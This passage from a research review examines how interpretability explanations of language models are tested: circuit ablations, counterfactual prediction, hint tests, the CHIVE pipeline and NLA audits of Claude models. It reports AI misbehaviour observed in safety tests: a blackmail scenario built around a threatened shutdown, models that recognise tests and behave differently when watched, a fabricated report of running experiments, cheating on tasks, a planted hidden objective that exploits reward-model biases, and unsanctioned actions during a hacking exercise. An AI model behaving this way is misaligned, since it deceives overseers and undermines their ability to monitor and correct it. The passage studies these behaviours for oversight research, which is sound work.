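The researchers blame what they call context distortion. The components in the circuit receive unusual inputs from the ablated parts, and a circuit may score well because it tolerates these inputs. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the signals the intact model would have supplied. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

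The search tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and needed only one to work, so 96% is not the chance that a given repair succeeds. It would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking. Still, the circuits did not change, so the replaced signals must have contributed to the errors.

### Circuits that every task needs

A tester can also ablate the circuit and predict that the model will fail at the task. This prediction often comes true even when the circuit is not specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. But on average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage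 points more than ablating another task's circuit.

Most of the circuits contained the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A random set of components is too weak a control because it leaves out parts of the model that almost any task needs.

Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied widely between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the units that mattered in at least half of its examples. These units made up 89% of a typical example's circuit when they were whole components, but only 4% when they were neurons. An explanation of how the model does addition would therefore either not be specific to addition or be incomplete for most sums. The results above are for EAP with integrated gradients, but a second discovery method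 showed the same contrast.

### Predicting answers to changed prompts

Explanations written in words may not mention any of the model's components, so a tester checks them by changing the prompt. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it lets people correctly infer how the model would answer related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly, and the tester can check this by asking the model.

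Chen and colleagues measure precision, the share of predictions drawn from an explanation that match the model's answers, and generality, the variety of questions to which the explanation applies. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. This explanation sounded sensible and implied that pork belly would be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it would not be. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, and the explanations that people found most plausible were not the most precise.

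Readers might have predicted many of those answers without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

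If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gain is 20%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 30 percentage points possible. One study tested 18 language models on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's record. The changed inputs were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. The models' explanations of their own answers gave gains of 11% to 37%, and they helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer.

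Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

### Planted hints and ordinary questions

Many tests of explanations add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", then remove it and check whether the model's answer changes. A faithful explanation should mention the hint if and only if it changed the answer. The test is easy to run and gives a clear result, but it only checks for an influence the tester already knows about.

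In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that another model could use to predict their answers to changed questions. The prediction score rose by 35 points on questions with hints and by 2 points on ordinary related questions, such as one that asks for the least of something instead of the most. *Would this change your answer?* cites this gap as a reason to doubt that success with hints carries over to other settings.

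However, the two gains are on different scales. Hase and Potts measured accuracy for ordinary questions. For hints, they used the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that a monitor catches and the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. Suppose a hint changes 16% of answers. A monitor that always reports "no influence" is 84% accurate but scores 0 on the second measure, because it catches nothing. If it then catches a quarter of the influenced answers without any false alarms, its accuracy rises by 4 points and its score on the second measure rises by 50.

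The researchers also made the ordinary questions hard by keeping only those on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. A gain of 2 points is small, but the drop from 35 to 2 exaggerates the difference between the settings.

### How CHIVE investigates an unplanned behaviour

In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* introduced CHIVE, a four-step automated pipeline that looks for the causes of behaviours nobody planted.

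1. **Sampling.** The model under test answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to detect the behaviour in a single answer.
3. **Investigation.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
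4. **Verification.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weakly supported investigations are dropped.

In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the parameter names were misleading the model. After the agent renamed them a and b, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong.

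The benchmark turns such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. It counts a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, counts it as false if the change was at most 15, and leaves out anything in between. The table applies this rule to several of the randomNum experiments.

| Edit | Wrong answers out of 30 | Change in points | Label |
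|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | – | – |
| Rename the parameters a and b | 1 | 83 | True |
| Rename them range and offset | 6 | 67 | True |
| Rename them upper and lower | 17 | 30 | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 22 | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 28 | 7 | False |

The gap between 15 and 50 allows for sampling noise. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, the difference between the two rates can have a standard error of up to 13 points. A "false" label therefore means the measured effect was small, and the explanatory comment may still have helped a little.

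These labels come from running the model, so they don't depend on the agent's explanation being right. The researchers don't use the explanations as an answer key, since many probably miss part of the cause. An investigation for the benchmark costs about $1.90 in calls to Claude, plus running the model under test. The method needs no access to the model's weights.

### No gain from three tools that read activations

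The researchers then gave a predictor a conversation and a claim and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors had only this information, while others could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| What the predictor has | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
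| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With an NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With an SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. They didn't help Opus on a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. The results were no different when the researchers allowed more calls, showed more positions in the text, or restored the claims they had filtered out for being vague, confounded or hard to reproduce.

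The predictors did use what the tools returned. When a user had not named a Twitch channel, Gemma once chose "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting for an unrelated function. Opus got the claim right when it had only the conversation, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so it then concluded that the default setting didn't matter and got the claim wrong.

Among 479 claims whose edits changed Gemma's behaviour, a judge found only 3 (0.6%) for which the NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link. Vaguer clues were common but added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation.

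Opus may have predicted no effect because the link was missing. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made little difference.

### Why an accurate description may not help

The result covers only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that can change the model's internals could come close to running the experiment itself. They also did not test the gradient methods that did best on Pando. A tool that traces influence through the network might do better.

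Reading an activation and finding a cause are different tasks. An NLA's training doesn't require it to state what would happen with a different prompt. It could correctly describe every activation in the randomNum conversation without revealing that a and b would have led to the right answer.

A feature that tracks the right concept may still have little influence on the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found 15 SAE features in GPT-2 that responded strongly to particular names in the indirect-object task. Ablating one weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts when all 15 were ablated together.

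Planted behaviours are easier for such tools because they can look for a concept that doesn't appear in the prompt, such as a secret word. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can see it, so the tool would have to show which part of the prompt mattered.

Another possibility is that Opus had already predicted everything that could be predicted. The researchers don't know the highest achievable score, but it is probably a little higher than Opus's. They trained Qwen3-8B on tens of thousands of claims about its own behaviour, and it outperformed Opus by 0.015 AUROC on the unfiltered claims. This advantage did not seem to come from special access to its own workings, because in a separate experiment a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well.

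The models' own explanations did not help on these claims either, which seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the disagreement may come from the tasks, since explaining a yes-or-no decision about a patient's record is very different from explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation. After the researchers trained models to write better explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Whether an explanation scores well can therefore depend on which predictor uses it.

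A true explanation can also fail to help the reader predict a model's answers because the reader lacks some other fact. Mayne and colleagues give an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model correctly explains that it compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. To predict whether it would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader also needs to know the weight the model uses for a dollar bill.

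Failed predictions are easier to interpret when the explanation clearly implies them. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only 4 times. Moving the show didn't change its popularity, so popularity can't have been the main reason for the choice.

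## Validation on frontier models

Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers auditing it investigated whether the model knew it was in a safety test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and it may not mention that it has recognised the test. The researchers had nothing like CHIVE's counts of changed answers to rely on.

One such test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but its NLA produced the description "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". No record of the model's belief exists, so nobody can check this description directly.

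### Changing what the model should believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the NLA's reports changed to match. These are metamorphic tests. Let c be the model's average confidence that it is in a test, and let N be the share of transcripts in which the NLA reports such awareness. For source transcripts s and follow-up transcripts f, the relation is

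c(f) > c(s) ⇒ N(f) > N(s)

Testers can't measure c, so they have to assume that each change moves it in the expected direction.

To calculate N, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader looked for suspicions that the model had written out.

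| Change | Expected effect on N | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% on real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Higher or lower | Moved as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting test prompts as realistic requests | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |

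The 4% rate comes from 50 coding sessions inside Anthropic, two of which the NLA flagged. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated the rate as an approximate noise floor. On 7 of the 10 evaluations with rates above 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive coding and under 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude.

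Two flagged sessions out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate slightly above 5% may therefore be no different from real coding work, though 26% is well outside that range. The two flagged sessions also show that the NLA can mention evaluations because they are the topic, without the model believing it is in one. A harder control would use many real conversations about benchmarks.

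For the steering test, the researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and subtracted its activations on a matched prompt without that statement. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised N, and subtracting it lowered N. Both effects appeared even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), where the model wrote nothing about a test.

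The realism test changed only the user's prompt. One GPQA question gives measurements of an unknown compound and four possible answers. In the rewritten version, a chemist has just made the compound and asks which of the four it is.

### What else would pass these tests

A program that ignored activations and only looked for exam-like wording would pass the first and third tests, because both change the text. It would identify the wording correctly, but that wouldn't show whether the model believed it was being tested. The NLA sometimes identified SWE-bench by name, but a model can recognise a benchmark question and still think an ordinary user pasted it in.

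Steering is the strongest of the three tests because it changes activations directly, and a reader who sees only the text would miss the change whenever the response gave no sign of it. The test shows that the NLA can report a signal researchers added, but it doesn't show that the model's own suspicions use the same signal.

A failure would also have been hard to interpret, because these relations rest on assumptions about how Opus 4.6 reacts to its surroundings, whereas the relations for Shapley values rest on a definition. If N had risen after a prompt was rewritten, the NLA might have been wrong, or the rewritten prompt might have seemed even more artificial to the model.

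### The blackmail exception and the missing scale

On the blackmail test, the model's written suspicions that it was being tested outnumbered those the NLA reported. A written suspicion is good evidence of a real one, so the NLA must have missed some.

Part of the reason is sampling. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the written suspicion took up a small part of them. If it covered 1% of the tokens, 50 random tokens would miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. But the researchers also looked at tokens right beside the written suspicion and found no mention of a test in the explanations there. They leave open how the two measures are related.

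Because of the sampling, N also depends on how many tokens are checked. Suppose the NLA has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning a test at each token. Checking 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts, while checking 500 would flag 39%. The relation can't show which figure is right, because it tests only the order of the results. Rates of 10% and 20% would satisfy it, and so would 1% and 2%.

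Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore claim that N moves in the right direction, not that it is calibrated. A rate of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues knew the secret word in every trial, but nobody has transcripts for which the model's confidence that it is being tested is known.

One could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The researchers prefer the NLA because the question might prompt the model to notice clues it had missed the first time, and because the model might lie. They admit that the NLA could also infer more than the activation contains, although its only input is a single activation.

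### Evidence from outside the tool

Some explanations led to claims that researchers could check without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA's explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

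The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly supports their account of the cause, since the examples existed whether or not the NLA was right and the search could have failed. It gives weaker support to the NLA's exact description, because the model might have learned to answer translated-sounding English in another language without representing anything about the user's background.

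In another case, a user asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affects an output. A feature for "ends in 91" from before the tool call had a larger estimated effect than one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

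The NLA's output also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of the early calculation but does not test this interpretation.

### Editing an explanation and steering with the result

A third kind of check steers the model with an edited explanation. If z is the original text, z′ the edited one and h the model's activation, the steering works as follows:

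Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. They tried this on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

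The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, for which an earlier study had located the layer where the model plans its rhymes. The NLA for Opus may therefore have read the plan at a layer where the plan had less influence on the output.

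A simpler explanation for the successes is that a direction made from text full of mice makes the word "mouse" more likely. The edit from "rewarded" to "penalised" avoids this problem because it changed words about the reward, while the effect appeared in the model's choice of number. The user asked for a random odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. After the edit, it gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction, and it always answered with a number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

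### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the NLA on a model whose hidden objective was already known, which Marks and colleagues had built from Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no information about the original experiment. An audit succeeded if the investigator showed that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. An SAE revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

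The gain is real but small. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, ten audits would have a 75% chance of including at least one success, but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the investigator found. It also did not help when the investigator could search the documents from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" found the invented paper almost immediately.

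Two features of the set-up probably helped the NLA. First, the researchers placed it at a layer where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer named particular habits but never the objective, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Second, the NLA's weights were copied from the model under audit and held some knowledge of the invented paper, so its explanations might have come partly from that knowledge and not from the activation. Giving it activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a useful control. If its explanations still mentioned reward-model biases, those mentions would come from its training.

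### What Anthropic's system cards rely on

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. In its recent cards, Anthropic uses white-box tools to support claims about what a model knew when it misbehaved. In the Claude Mythos 5 card, for example, it relies on interpretability to conclude that the model is aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive.

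The standard of evidence varies. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the company treated repeated mentions of a concept at several positions as solid evidence. Repetition is a reasonable filter, but the same verbaliser writes every explanation, so it can make the same mistake several times. The company had better evidence about directions that represent emotions because it could test them by steering. Steering with positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering with negative emotions made such actions less common.

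Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a more automated process. A Claude-based investigator with an NLA read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for differences between the model's activations and its words. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In two of the groups, the model seemed to recognise a test; it behaved well anyway in one and took an unauthorised action in the other.

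In one transcript, the model wrote two strategies for a browser game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no way to run code in that session, so the report was false. The NLA described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript proves that the model invented the result, but not that it was aware of doing so. A paired session in which the model really ran the simulation would test the claim of awareness, because the NLA should then stop describing the result as invented.

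The published analysis of Mythos 5.1 includes no manipulations like those for Opus 4.6. Human review can catch explanations that contradict the transcript, but not ones that are plausible but unfaithful. The analysis also used transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, with activations from an early version of the model. The findings are therefore leads for further tests, not estimates of how often the finished model thinks this way.

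SAEs have a different practical problem, since a long transcript activates far too many features to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mentions that the Opus 4.6 audit used contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant ones. It also tests an SAE trained on Qwen-2.5-7B activations averaged over a whole message. Given these features, a judge could pick the right message out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary SAE features. But the judge preferred the averaged features as a full description in 77% of cases. Both scores measure how well the features describe a message, not whether they affect what the model does.

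### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic reports a score for Mythos 5.2 that combines the model's awareness of being tested with the effects of that awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reads each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

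If each model comes with its own newly trained explainer, a rise from 35% to 43% could reflect either a more aware model or a better explainer. A judge who connects awareness to a choice has interpreted the evidence rather than tested the connection by experiment. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a simple experiment that needs no explainer. Models were given a task with an opportunity to cheat, and a line at the start told them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers only one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative, but it measures an effect on behaviour,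 which the 43% figure does not.

The effect may also depend on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on this research, describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which reasoning about evaluation made a model take fewer covert actions. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that recognising an artificial scenario did not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour. When Gemini treated the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise, it took more unethical actions. A yes-or-no measure of awareness would not distinguish this case from the one in the OpenAI and Apollo Research study.

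This also matters for real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists this investigation among the team's recent work and notes that such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team now prioritises monitoring activations, partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

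### How far each strategy has scaled

Researchers have tried few of the substitutes for a test oracle on models as large as these.

| Strategy | Largest examples | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Linear classifiers, and synthetic activations with 16,384 features | Nobody can derive the mechanism of a large trained model |
| Construction | InterpBench's small transformers; arithmetic circuits in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, though not as a test of explainers | Someone has to write the program |
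| Planting | Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5 | Cost of retraining, and doubts about realism |
| Relations between runs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lack of relations that testers can justify |
| Controls | Pythia 6.9B with random weights; a random steering direction on Claude Opus 4.6 | Access to weights, and the cost of training an explainer for each random copy |
| Agreement | NLA reconstruction and comparison with SAE features on Claude Opus 4.6 | Access to activations, and errors that both results share |
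| Prediction | Gemma-3-27B for tools that read activations; GPT-5.2 for a model's own explanations; edited explanations on Claude Opus 4.6 | Many runs for each claim, and access to internals for claims about mechanism |

Prediction tests may soon cover much larger models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), checks descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons will fire and to write new inputs that should activate them. It also compares neurons with random directions. Neurons are already part of the model, so finding them doesn't require training an SAE or an NLA. These checks don't measure a neuron's effect on the output, which still needs a separate test.

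More computing power would relax some of the limits in the table. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so checking 50 positions takes about 25,000 tokens per transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and real audits often involve longer transcripts. Explainers that use less compute would let testers check more positions, which would help with cases like the blackmail test.

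Tests that read or change activations need access to the model's internals. For a closed model, the developer either runs these tests itself or decides who else may run them.

Even with enough computing power and access to the model, testers still need a metamorphic relation to test. Evaluation awareness suits metamorphic testing because people have a fair idea of what makes a situation look like a test. If an NLA reported an unfamiliar goal, a tester would first have to work out which changes to the prompt should strengthen that goal and which should weaken it.
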